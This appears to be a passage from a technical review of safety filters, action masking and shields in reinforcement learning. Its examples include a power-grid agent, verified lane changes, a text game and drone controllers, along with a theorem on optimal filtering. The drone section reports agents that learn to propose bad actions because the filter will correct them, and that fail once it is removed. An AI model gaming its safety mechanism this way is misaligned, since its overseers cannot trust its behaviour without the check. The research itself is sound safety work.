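Their agent's main task is to prevent power lines from overloading. It does this mostly by changing connections inside substations, where each line, generator or consumer can connect to either of two metal bars. Switching a connection changes the route electricity takes through the network. In the simulator, a line that stays overloaded for 15 minutes disconnects automatically and stays off for an hour. Its current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn and cause a blackout.

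The smaller of the two test grids had 36 substations and 59 lines, with 66,918 possible switching actions. Simulating all of them every five minutes would take too long, so the agent works in stages:

1. A neural network gives each action a probability, and the K actions with the highest probabilities become the candidate set. K was normally 100.
2. The simulator predicts the state of the grid after each candidate.
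3. The program removes candidates that break a rule of the grid, such as those that cut off a consumer.
4. It executes the remaining candidate with the lowest risk.

The risk is the load on the most heavily used line:

risk = max over all lines of ( predicted current / maximum current )

Suppose one action would leave three lines at 60%, 80% and 95% of capacity, and another would leave them at 86%, 87% and 88%. The agent chooses the second action, which has a risk of 0.88, even though it puts more total load on the lines.

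This reverses the usual roles of value and safety. The cooling agent removes risky candidates and then picks the cheapest, while the grid agent picks the safest candidate from a list its network proposes, so cost and long-term reward affect its decision only through that list. The check covers only one step, and the simulator's forecast may be wrong. An action that lowers the load for the next five minutes could still leave the grid poorly prepared for the evening peak, unless the network has learned not to propose it.

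### Training by evolutionary search

The grid agent is not value-based. Its network learns no Q-values, and Zhou and colleagues could not train it by the usual gradient methods either, because the simulator stands between the network's output and the executed action. They used an evolutionary method instead. It makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and runs every copy through complete episodes. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise that earned high rewards:

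θ ← θ + α × (1 / nσ) × Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the learning rate, n for the number of copies and σ for the size of the noise. Rᵢ is the total reward of copy i, and εᵢ is the noise it received.

Each copy acts through the simulator and the check, so its reward reflects the filtered actions and the network learns to produce useful lists. Each update used 10,000 simulated episodes and took about an hour on 500 processors. The agent performed well after roughly 100 updates, or about a million episodes.

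A value-based agent could use the same decision process by simulating the K actions with the highest Q-values. It could then choose either the least risky action or the highest-valued one that passes.

### The experiment on K

Zhou and colleagues trained agents with different values of K. With K = 1, the simulator had nothing to choose between, and the agent performed about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods. Performance rose steadily as K increased.

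Training with a larger K taught the networks to propose better candidates, so the benefit did not come only from examining more actions at each decision. When the researchers ran all the trained networks with K = 100, those trained with larger sets still did better. One likely reason is that training with K = 100 rewards a network for supplying a varied list that contains a suitable action, whereas training with K = 1 requires it to rank a good action first.

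The researchers argue that K should not grow to include every action, because the agent would then take whatever action the simulator rated safest at the next step, and the network's estimates of long-term reward would have no influence.

With K = 100, the method clearly outperformed a DQN and two other learning methods. These baselines did not search with the simulator, and the result for K = 1 suggests that the search accounts for much of the difference. The agent also won both tracks of a 2020 competition, which tested each entry in 24 new scenarios. It scored 59.26 against the runner-up's 46.89 in the track with sudden attacks on power lines, and 25.53 against 24.66 in the track with a growing share of renewable energy.

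### Verified lane changes

A car on a motorway has a short list of high-level actions, such as changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane or staying in its lane. Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, trained a DQN to choose among these actions on simulated motorways and drive as close as possible to a desired speed. The DQN took only 13 numbers as input, and a formal check allowed only actions verified as safe. The agent learned the task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

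*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) extended this work to recorded traffic. For each action, a planner computes a path up to 2.7 seconds long and adds an emergency stop at the end. Another program computes every place the surrounding vehicles could reach in that time, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing. The action passes if the car's path never overlaps those places and ends in a viable state. If no action passes, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane.

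The car must also keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front:

distance = (v² − u²) / (2b) + v × t

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, b is the strongest braking (11.5 m/s²) and t is the reaction time (0.32 seconds). At 35 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, the required distance is 14.1 + 11.2 = 25.3 metres.

The recordings came from German motorways and lasted about 12 seconds each. The researchers removed one car from each recording and had the agent try to reach the place where that car had ended up. In a preliminary comparison without the check, a DQN reached the goal in 89.7% of test scenarios and PPO in 93.5%, and PPO trained in half the time. They therefore used PPO for the main experiment, both with an LSTM, which carries over information from earlier moments, and with a simpler MLP, which uses only the current one.

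| Agent | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no check | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP, no check | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with check | 0% | 87.5% |
| MLP with check | 0% | 75.4% |

The filtered agents never violated the safe distance, although the recorded human drivers sometimes did. The agents drove at about the same average speed as the humans but were more cautious in dense traffic, where other cars might reach most of the road. The collision figures exclude accidents that the agent did not cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind, because the recorded cars could not react to the agent.

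When the check was switched off after training, agents that had trained with it collided in 23% (LSTM) and 27% (MLP) of scenarios, compared with about 1% for agents that had trained without it. As in the Snake experiment, the agents trained with the check had not learned which situations were dangerous.

Agents that received the check only after training had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two agents trained with the check. In the lane-changing study by Kalweit and colleagues, by contrast, the agent that received its rules only after training performed worst. The results may differ because the German recordings rarely required a lane change, so the check seldom overrode a plan the agent had learned.

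### The cost of checking traffic

The check made each training step about 49 times slower, at 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, because the program had to plan and verify a path for every action. The filtered agents trained for a third as many steps as the unfiltered ones, so their training took about 16 times as much computation in total.

Computing a shield in advance avoids this work while the car is driving, but the shield grows quickly with the number of situations it has to cover. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that keep cars at least 20 metres apart on a simulated motorway. The shield for two lanes and a fixed speed had a size of 358 and took 0.1 seconds to compute, while the one for three lanes and a variable speed had a size of 232,216 and took 50 seconds.

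A simpler check takes much less computation. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026), several connected cars learn together using value-based methods. A mask blocks a lane change if, at current speeds, the car would be less than 2.5 seconds from colliding with a vehicle in the new lane. None of the learning agents collided in 100 simulated test episodes, while a rule-based driver collided in up to 2%.

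Time to collision is a weak test by itself. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 metres will never collide at their current speeds, so the mask would allow the lane change. The safe-distance formula requires 9.6 metres, in case the car in front brakes. The system had other protection, including automatic distance control and a program that stopped two cars from moving into the same gap, so its clean record does not show that the mask would be enough alone.

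### A 2026 successor with eleven networks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared a plain DQN, a filtered DQN and a new design of their own. The filtered DQN uses the method of Mirchevska and colleagues, which checks actions from the highest Q-value down and executes the first that passes. All the experiments ran in CARLA, a driving simulator.

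The new agent can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. A table lists the permitted actions for each combination of safe and unsafe distances to the cars ahead and behind in the current lane and the next one. If only the car directly ahead is too close, for example, the agent may slow down or change lanes. If all four distances are too short, the table permits only keeping the current speed. The agent therefore always has a permitted action, but there is no proof that keeping its speed is safe in that case.

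When a choice fails the check, the new agent switches to a network trained without the rejected action. There are eleven DQNs, one for the full set of four actions and one for each subset of two or three. Each network's Bellman target takes the maximum over its own actions, regardless of which are safe in the next state. A network without "change lanes" therefore estimates future returns as if the car could never change lanes again, even though the agent usually tries the full network first at the next step.

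The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision, followed by the average reward. In the adversarial versions, nearby cars sometimes force their way into the agent's lane. "Revised rules" means the filtered DQN with changes to how it represents lanes and actions, including a rule that counts a car near the lane marking as in both lanes.

| Task | Plain DQN | Filtered DQN | Filtered, revised rules | Eleven DQNs |
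|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6%, −161 | 100%, 213 | 100%, 214 | 100%, 218 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0%, −238 | 38.0%, −72 | 87.5%, 100 | 92.9%, 155 |
| Merging | 97.3%, 182 | 100%, 238 | 100%, 208 | 100%, 240 |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0%, 99 | 89.7%, 95 | 88.5%, 93 | 95.4%, 114 |
| Exiting | 62.1%, −39 | 99.7%, 51 | 99.4%, 59 | 100%, 73 |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5%, −91 | 66.6%, 0 | 85.8%, 21 | 92.7%, 35 |

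In ordinary traffic, the check prevented nearly all collisions and raised the reward. These results are linked because the reward subtracts up to 320 points for a collision and, on the two-lane road, adds points for keeping a safe distance. The higher reward is therefore not evidence that the car drove faster with the check.

The original check was much less effective when other cars cut in, because the safe distance allows for a car ahead braking as hard as it can but not for one suddenly appearing from the next lane. On the two-lane road, the revised rules raised the share of episodes without a collision from 38.0% to 87.5%. Adding the eleven networks and a new reward raised it by only about five percentage points more. The revised rules also helped when exiting, but not when merging.

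Even the best agent collided in about 7% of adversarial two-lane episodes, and in 13.4% when the road had more lanes. Yan and colleagues also made the task easier than real driving. The agent read the exact position and speed of every car from the simulator instead of using cameras or radar, and it never drove faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h).

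## What filtering does to learning speed

Agents with a safety filter often learn faster than agents without one. They have fewer actions to try, and fewer of their episodes end early in failure, both of which usually help. But they also learn less about the blocked actions and their consequences, which can slow learning and leave them unprepared if the filter is removed. Most experiments measure only the combined effect of these factors.

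### Fewer actions to try

An agent that stores its estimates in a table has to learn the value of each action in each state separately. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that Q-learning needs at most about

|S| × |A| / ( (1 − γ)⁴ × ε² )

samples to bring every estimate within ε of its correct value with high probability. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a newer proof of the same bound.

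In a problem with 1,000 states and 20 actions, a filter that permits 5 actions in each state reduces the number of values to learn from 20,000 to 5,000, so the bound falls to a quarter. The proof assumes a simulator that supplies one sample of every action in every state in each round. The number of rounds hardly depends on the number of actions, so the saving comes from needing fewer samples per round. If the filter permits only 5 actions in half of the states and all 20 in the rest, 12,500 values remain and the saving is about 38%.

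On the hardest finite problems, every algorithm needs more samples as the number of actions grows. Li and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound of about |S| × |A| / ( (1 − γ)³ × ε² ) samples for these problems. But the discount factor can matter far more than the number of actions. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the Q-learning bound by 10,000.

A real agent usually learns from a single stream of experience and tries some actions much more often than others. For this case, the bound in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps the agent spends on the state-action pair it tries least.

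The effect on learning speed also depends on what the filter does with a blocked choice. Suppose an agent explores at random and the filter blocks 15 of its 20 actions. With masking, the agent chooses only among the five permitted actions and tries each 20% of the time. If the filter instead replaces every blocked choice with "stop", a permitted action, the agent stops 80% of the time and tries each of the other four only 5% of the time. It would try those four just as often without a filter, so by this measure the filter does not speed up learning. Replacing each blocked choice with a random permitted action brings the rate back to 20% for each.

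### Why the bound is not a prediction

The bound limits how many samples Q-learning can need in the worst case, not how many a particular agent will need, and different proofs give very different limits for the same algorithm. An older bound listed by Li and colleagues grows with the square of the number of actions, and one in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) grows with the sixth power. Cutting 20 actions to 5 divides the first of these by 16 and the second by 4,096, instead of by 4.

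The bounds also assume that values are stored in a table, with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Chen and colleagues restrict their theory mainly to finite problems without function approximation, which excludes neural networks. A network generalizes across states and actions, so a few attempts may be enough to lower its value estimates for a whole group of useless actions. Masking those actions would then speed up learning less than the formula implies.

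Sharing one network across states can also make masking more valuable. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how agents that adjust action probabilities directly can learn to avoid an action where it is valid because it failed where it was invalid. Suppose "open door" fails in ten rooms that have no door. The network makes the action less probable in general, including in an eleventh room that has one. A mask prevents this because the agent never tries the action where it is invalid.

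### A text game with 1,227 commands

An early test with a long action list used Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s. The player types commands such as "open mailbox", and most commands make no sense in most places. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained a DQN that learned to eliminate the commands that made no sense. Those commands were useless rather than dangerous, so the experiment isolates the benefit of a shorter list better than a test in which unsafe actions cause crashes.

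An agent needs many samples to learn from reward alone that an action is useless. A command that changes nothing delays the agent by only one step, so with γ = 0.99 its value is just 1% below that of the best action. Zahavy and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed to distinguish such close values grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.99. In a text game, a reply such as "you cannot take that" identifies the mistake immediately, so they expect eliminating these actions to speed up learning by a factor of roughly the total number of actions divided by the number that remain.

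Their agent trains a second network to predict whether the game will reject each command. It eliminates a command if

predicted rejection − uncertainty > 0.6

Subtracting an uncertainty of 0.2 from a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.7, and the agent drops the command. With an uncertainty of 0.4, the result is 0.5 and the agent keeps it. Higher uncertainty therefore makes the agent more likely to keep an action, whereas it should make a safety filter more likely to remove one. The agent must also try a command several times before eliminating it, which is acceptable for "eat mailbox" but not for driving into a wall.

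The DQN applies the resulting mask to its Bellman targets as well as its choices. Zahavy and colleagues compared it with an ordinary DQN, averaging five training runs:

- **Finding an egg.** With 209 commands, both agents learned the task well. With 309 commands and episodes of 100 steps, the agent with elimination learned considerably faster. When the episodes lasted 200 steps, both again did well.
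- **Finding a troll.** This longer task had 215 commands. The agent with elimination clearly outperformed the ordinary DQN and did about as well as an agent that received only 35 relevant commands from the start.
- **The whole game.** The agent with elimination learned faster and scored more than the ordinary DQN. After a million steps, its best scores averaged 39 points with a list of 131 commands, but only 16 with 1,227. The maximum is 350. Another million steps raised the first score to 44 and left the second unchanged.

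Elimination therefore helped, but a long action list still slowed learning. Other approaches also improved results. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reports that a DQN with a different network scored 40 points in a million steps without elimination. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) reports that one agent needed about half as many steps as Zahavy and colleagues' agent to reach a comparable score, but that all its agents got stuck at 35 points.

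### Newer tests of masking

*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) applies masking to a DQN that assigns tasks on an assembly line. The paper reports that masking can significantly speed up learning for both DQN and PPO.

Han and colleagues' Sudoku experiments show how the benefit of filtering can change with the number of actions. Each action writes one number in one cell, so an n×n board has n³ actions. The table gives the final reward for PPO with their learned mask, and for PPO and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) without a mask.

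| Board | Actions | Rainbow | PPO | PPO with learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4×4 | 64 | −2.6 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5×5 | 125 | −4.5 | −5.2 | 2.7 |

The mask made no difference on the smallest board, but agents without it failed on the two largest. Both the number of actions and the number of moves needed to fill the board change between rows. A learned mask helps less at the very start of training because it is still inaccurate. The agent with the mask broke the rules somewhat more often in that period than later.

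### Fewer episodes cut short

If an episode ends at the first failure, an agent that keeps failing learns mostly about the beginning of its task. Suppose a goal is 50 steps away and random exploration causes a fatal mistake on 5% of steps. Only about 8% of episodes last long enough to reach the goal, and the average episode ends after about 20 steps. A filter that prevents the mistakes lets every episode continue, so the agent sees the later states much more often.

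Filtering can determine whether an agent learns at all. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that their unfiltered drone controllers failed to converge when episodes ended at the first violation. They therefore let episodes continue after a violation in their main comparison, so the filter's advantage there must have come from something other than longer episodes.

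### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and keeping a quadrotor hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All the filters used the same verified set of safe states, so differences in the results come from how each filter changed the agent's actions.

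The experiments covered five learners. DQN and one version of PPO chose from a finite list of actions, while TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and a second version of PPO chose continuous actions. Each configuration had ten training runs, which lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

None of the filtered agents broke a safety limit. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe choices with random safe actions gave the highest average reward across the five learners. Penalizing agents for proposing actions that the filter blocked improved both replacement and projection, and the average then exceeded that of the unfiltered agents. Recording the executed action, or both the proposed and executed actions, helped with projection but reduced the average reward with replacement.

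Results differed greatly between learners, which the averages don't show. In tests after training on the quadrotor, the three learners with continuous actions scored between −0.86 and −0.90 without a filter and between −0.15 and −0.44 with one, where values nearer zero are better. The version of PPO with a finite list of actions scored −0.11 without a filter and broke no limits in the tests, so it had much less to gain from filtering. The ranking of the filters also varied between learners, with masking scoring best for TD3.

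Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple masking method for the continuous actions in their study. It shrinks each control's range around a fixed centre, which may exclude many safe actions. The overall average for masking includes results from this method, so it is a poor guide to how masking works with a discrete action set.

#### The DQN results

On the pendulum, the DQN scored −0.07 in nearly every configuration, with or without a filter, so that task reveals little about which method is best. The quadrotor results varied more:

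| What the DQN recorded | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Executed action | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Both | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The simplest record did as well as any other with replacement, where the differences were small, but all three alternatives improved on it with projection. So although the penalty helped on average, it helped the DQN only with projection.

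Masking scored −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The DQN's other scores were close to zero, so this wide spread suggests that masking worked well in some cases and badly in others. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that masking generally performs well with finite lists of actions, but their quadrotor results for DQN do not strongly support this.

#### Comparing intervention rates

For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps where the filter changed the agent's action. A masked agent never proposes a blocked action, so its rate would always be zero. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the average size of the permitted set during an episode with the set's size when the system is at its target position.

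A 20% rate for replacement means that the filter overruled one choice in five, while the same figure for masking describes the size of a set. The benchmark therefore supports the finding that replacement intervened less than projection, but not a similar comparison between replacement and masking.

#### Penalties with and without a filter

In the benchmark, the filter already enforced the rule, so the penalty only had to discourage the agent from relying on corrections. Its benefit is therefore consistent with *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), which argues that penalizing invalid actions is a poor way to learn which actions are permitted. A penalty mixes a fixed yes-or-no fact with a noisy reward, so the agent needs many samples to separate them.

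### Training a drone with its filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied filtering during training in more detail. All their learners used PPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about value-based agents. The task was to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a quadrotor that followed the path perfectly would leave it.

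The filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the proposed action that still allows the drone to reach a safe final region. The researchers added it to training in three ways:

1. **Filter the actions.** The drone executes the corrected action, while PPO learns from the proposed one.
2. **Penalize corrections.** The reward falls by α × (size of the correction)², where α sets the strength of the penalty.
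3. **Start safely.** Each episode begins in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

Each version was trained five times and then tested with the filter on. The version with all three changes and α = 1 averaged a return of 214 out of a possible 250. An agent trained without any of the changes averaged 200, and the best agent that was instead penalized for actual violations averaged 210. The improvement in final return was modest over both alternatives.

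The difference during training was much larger. The agent without a filter or penalty was outside the limits on 83% of steps, compared with 0.2% for the filtered agent. The filter allowed a few violations because the researchers had relaxed its limits slightly so it could always find a solution. Starting episodes in safe states also improved convergence noticeably, so the filter's corrections were not the only cause of the faster learning.

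The team also trained controllers in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real drone. Over five flights, the version with all three changes and α = 1 averaged a return of 316 out of 375. An agent trained without a filter or a penalty for violations averaged 264, and one trained with a penalty averaged 312. As in simulation, a good penalty gave most of the improvement in final return, but it allowed more violations during training.

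### Faster early reward and faster convergence

A filter can raise the reward from the first episode, before the agent has learned anything, because it stops the worst actions. This makes learning look faster than it is. Suppose an unfiltered agent's reward rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 1,000 episodes, while a filtered agent's rises from 60 to 100 over the same period. After 100 episodes, they earn 10 and 64. The filtered agent reaches a reward of 80 after 500 episodes and the unfiltered agent after 800, but both need 1,000 episodes to converge.

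In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the filtered agents received more reward early in training and converged about as fast as the unfiltered agents, or faster. The early advantage was the more consistent result. Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded agents also tended to learn faster, but an early lead in reward alone would not demonstrate faster learning.

In the drone study, the measured speedup depended heavily on the target. Versions that filtered actions and started safely reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed. They needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, a higher target. The best filtered version needed only 1.8 times fewer steps to pass 200 than the fastest unfiltered agent that received a penalty for violations.

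Counting steps also leaves out the computing time the filter adds. With all three changes, each training step took about five times as long as in standard training, so if reaching 200 takes 2.5 times fewer steps, it still takes about twice as much computing time. In the more realistic simulator, the drone model was slow and the filter added only about 14% to the time for each step, so fewer steps would save computing time as well. On a real drone, every step takes a fixed amount of flying time, so saving steps is usually worth more than saving computation.

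### Dependence on the filter

As the Snake and lane-changing experiments showed, an agent that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this by switching the filter off after training:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
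| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agents with the highest returns depended almost completely on the filter. With a weak penalty, they benefited from proposing bad actions that the filter then corrected. Raising the penalty weight α from 1 to 10 lowered returns by about 3 points with the filter on but kept the average return from collapsing with the filter off. Performance became less reliable, with the standard deviation rising from 14 to 50 points.

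Even after training with the penalty, every version violated the limits when it flew without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. A stable average return therefore does not show that the filter can be removed safely.

A penalty for corrections has no effect on a masked DQN because it never proposes a blocked action. To prepare the agent to work without its mask, the designer would also have to train it on the blocked actions, as in the Snake experiment.

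### When filtering slows learning

Filtering can interfere with learning if the agent records the wrong action. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, which is false if the agent records actions the filter chose. On the quadrotor, PPO with a finite list and random replacement scored −0.13 when it recorded its own proposals. When it recorded the executed actions, it scored −0.42, and the filter still replaced its proposals on 82% of steps after training. Q-learning is off-policy, so it doesn't need data from its current policy, and the DQN's score fell only from −0.05 to −0.07.

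Masking also lowered the final reward of PPO with a finite list of actions, from −0.11 without a filter to −0.25. Krasowski and colleagues note that unfiltered agents can sometimes learn more about how a system behaves by trying unsafe actions, but they do not establish whether that caused the lower reward here.

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which usually lies on the edge of the permitted set. The researchers found that taking this action often left few safe actions for the next step, and that after several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had very little left to explore. They suggest projecting to an action some distance inside the edge instead.

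Results can also differ between tasks in the same study. In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), which tests masks for continuous actions, a mask that kept an average of 70% of the action space led to much faster learning in one task. In another, PPO without a mask scored slightly higher than the best masked agent and almost always used actions that the mask would have excluded.

A mask that removes more actions leaves the agent less to learn, but it can also remove the best action. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) compares masks for an agent that stores cars in buffer lanes and retrieves them while trying to avoid colour changes. In one example, a mask that excludes only impossible moves leaves four actions, two for storing a car and two for retrieving one. A stricter mask, which forces the agent to retrieve a car,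 leaves two. If storing another car would have been better, an agent trained with the stricter mask can't discover this however long it trains.

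## The trade-off between safety and reward

Filtering can reduce reward in two ways. The safety rule may forbid the actions that earn the most reward, and no filter that enforces the rule can avoid this loss. The filter may also remove safe actions, which a better filter would keep. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter causes no loss of the second kind.

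### The perfect-filter theorem

The theorem concerns a hard rule, under which the system must never enter an unsafe state. Let A_safe(s) contain the actions in state s that are sure to lead to viable states. A perfect filter φ takes the agent's proposed action a and returns the action to execute, such that

- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), and
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

The filter therefore intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest region where it can stay safe. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in this region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time.

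Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter on. The best policy the agent can learn with the filter earns as much as the best policy that never breaks the rule, provided the same filter stays on after training.

The first result follows by induction, as it does for any filter that keeps the system in viable states. For the second, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, which makes the filtered problem another Markov decision process. The usual conditions for tabular Q-learning still apply, so the algorithm must keep trying every proposal in every state.

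The third result depends on one equation:

max Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions a = max Q(s, b) over the actions b in A_safe(s)

In the earlier valve example, projection replaced both unsafe settings with setting 3, so the five proposals are worth 3, 6, 2, 2 and 2. The maximum is 6, the same as among the safe settings alone, so the poor replacement causes no lasting loss of reward.

Since the equation holds in every state, the filtered problem and the problem with only safe actions have the same Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so both problems have the same optimal values. A DQN with a masked target uses the right-hand side directly, so the argument also applies to action masking.

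The comparison is with the best safe policy, so an agent that is allowed to break the safety rule can still earn more reward. The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

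These results support the claim about safety more directly than the claim about reward. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so matching other methods does not show that the agents reached it. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task itself. The filtered agents used soft actor-critic with continuous controls, so the experiment is indirect evidence about agents with discrete action sets.

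### How the assumptions fail

A filter that rejects some safe actions can still keep the system safe. The agent then learns the best policy among those the filter permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy. If the filter always leaves an action whose value is within g of the best safe action's, the total loss is at most

g / (1 − γ)

With g = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10, compared with a total discounted return of 100 for an agent that could receive a reward of 1 at every step. But if the filter wrongly blocks the only route to a goal, the agent loses all the reward for reaching it.

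If the filter accepts an unsafe action, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Successful learning can make the problem worse, because an agent that converges to the best policy in the filtered problem will find any dangerous action that passes the filter and yields high reward.

A coarse action list changes both the viable region and the best policy. The car that could only brake gently had a smaller viable region than the same car with full braking. Even with a perfect filter, the agent can do no better than the best safe policy that uses the listed actions, and a much better action may lie between two of them. A redrawn list may also contain no safe action.

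The theorem also does not extend to rules that permit some risk. Under such rules, how much reward the agent loses depends on where the designer allows the risk. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a coin toss decides between two rooms, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. Suppose the harmless actions give no reward, while the fatal action gives 1 in the first room and 5 in the second. A shield that allows the fatal action only in the first room limits the average reward to 0.5, while one that allows it only in the second room permits 2.5 at the same risk. Neither shield can allow any more without exceeding the limit, a property that Heck and colleagues call saturation.

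### How false acceptances accumulate

A longer candidate list is more likely to contain a safe action, but it also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly passes each unsafe candidate with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one of n unsafe candidates is

1 − 0.99^n

This is about 10% for 10 candidates and 63% for 100.

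Whether the agent then executes an unsafe action depends on how an action's danger relates to its estimated value. The table assumes that 10% of proposals are safe and that the filter passes them all. In the third column, safe and unsafe actions have the same spread of estimated values. In the fourth, every unsafe action has a higher estimated value than every safe one.

| Candidates | No safe candidate | Unsafe action executed, values unrelated to safety | Unsafe action executed, unsafe actions worth more |
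|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8.2% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% | 60% |

If an action's value is unrelated to its safety, drawing more candidates barely changes how often the agent acts unsafely. About 8% of the candidates that pass the filter are unsafe regardless of how many are drawn, so the agent picks an unsafe one about 8% of the time. If unsafe actions have higher values, drawing more candidates increases the risk, because the agent picks the highest-valued candidate and the filter only has to wrongly accept one unsafe action. Many real tasks are closer to this second case, since cutting a corner or driving faster often increases both reward and risk.

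Errors in the agent's value estimates add to the problem, because when the agent picks the highest-valued action from a long list, it is more likely to pick one with an overestimated value and an underestimated risk.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic, because a safety critic that misjudges one action will often misjudge similar ones. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes a given list less likely to contain any errors, but when errors occur, the critic may misjudge many candidates at once. If the list and the critic are both fixed, the critic will repeat its mistakes whenever the agent returns to the same state.

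### Choosing the threshold and the number of candidates

The threshold and the length of the list should be chosen together. Suppose safe actions have a true risk of 2% and unsafe ones a risk of 10%, and the critic's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The agent draws 100 candidates, of which 10 are safe on average.

| Risk threshold | Safe actions rejected | Unsafe actions accepted | No safe candidate passes | At least one unsafe candidate passes |
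|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.003% | 87% |
| 4% | 16% | 0.13% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 3% | 31% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A threshold of 6% makes the two error rates equal, but it lets at least one unsafe candidate through in 87% of decisions. A threshold of 2% rejects half of the safe actions but almost always leaves at least one. A strict threshold therefore reduces coverage only slightly when the list of candidates is long. It can still reduce reward, because the agent has about five safe candidates to choose from instead of ten.

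With 10 candidates, the 2% threshold would leave no safe candidate in 60% of decisions. A designer with a short list has to loosen the threshold, improve the proposals or use the fallback often.

The exact figures depend on the assumed bell curve, and real critics can make much larger errors in unfamiliar states. Besides testing the critic on individual actions, the designer should therefore measure how often the whole procedure executes an unsafe action, using the same list length and selection rule as the system in operation.

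The danger comes from picking the candidate with the highest value. Longer lists kept improving performance on the power grid, where the simulator picked the candidate with the lowest predicted load on the lines instead of the one with the highest value.

### Hard and soft filtering

A filter can also make risky actions less likely instead of removing them. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their base agent is an actor-critic, not a value-based agent. Its network proposes actions and adapts to a new task by using the history of earlier episodes, without changing its weights. The filter considers every action in a discrete set, but for continuous controls it considers only a short list, usually of eight actions, drawn from this network.

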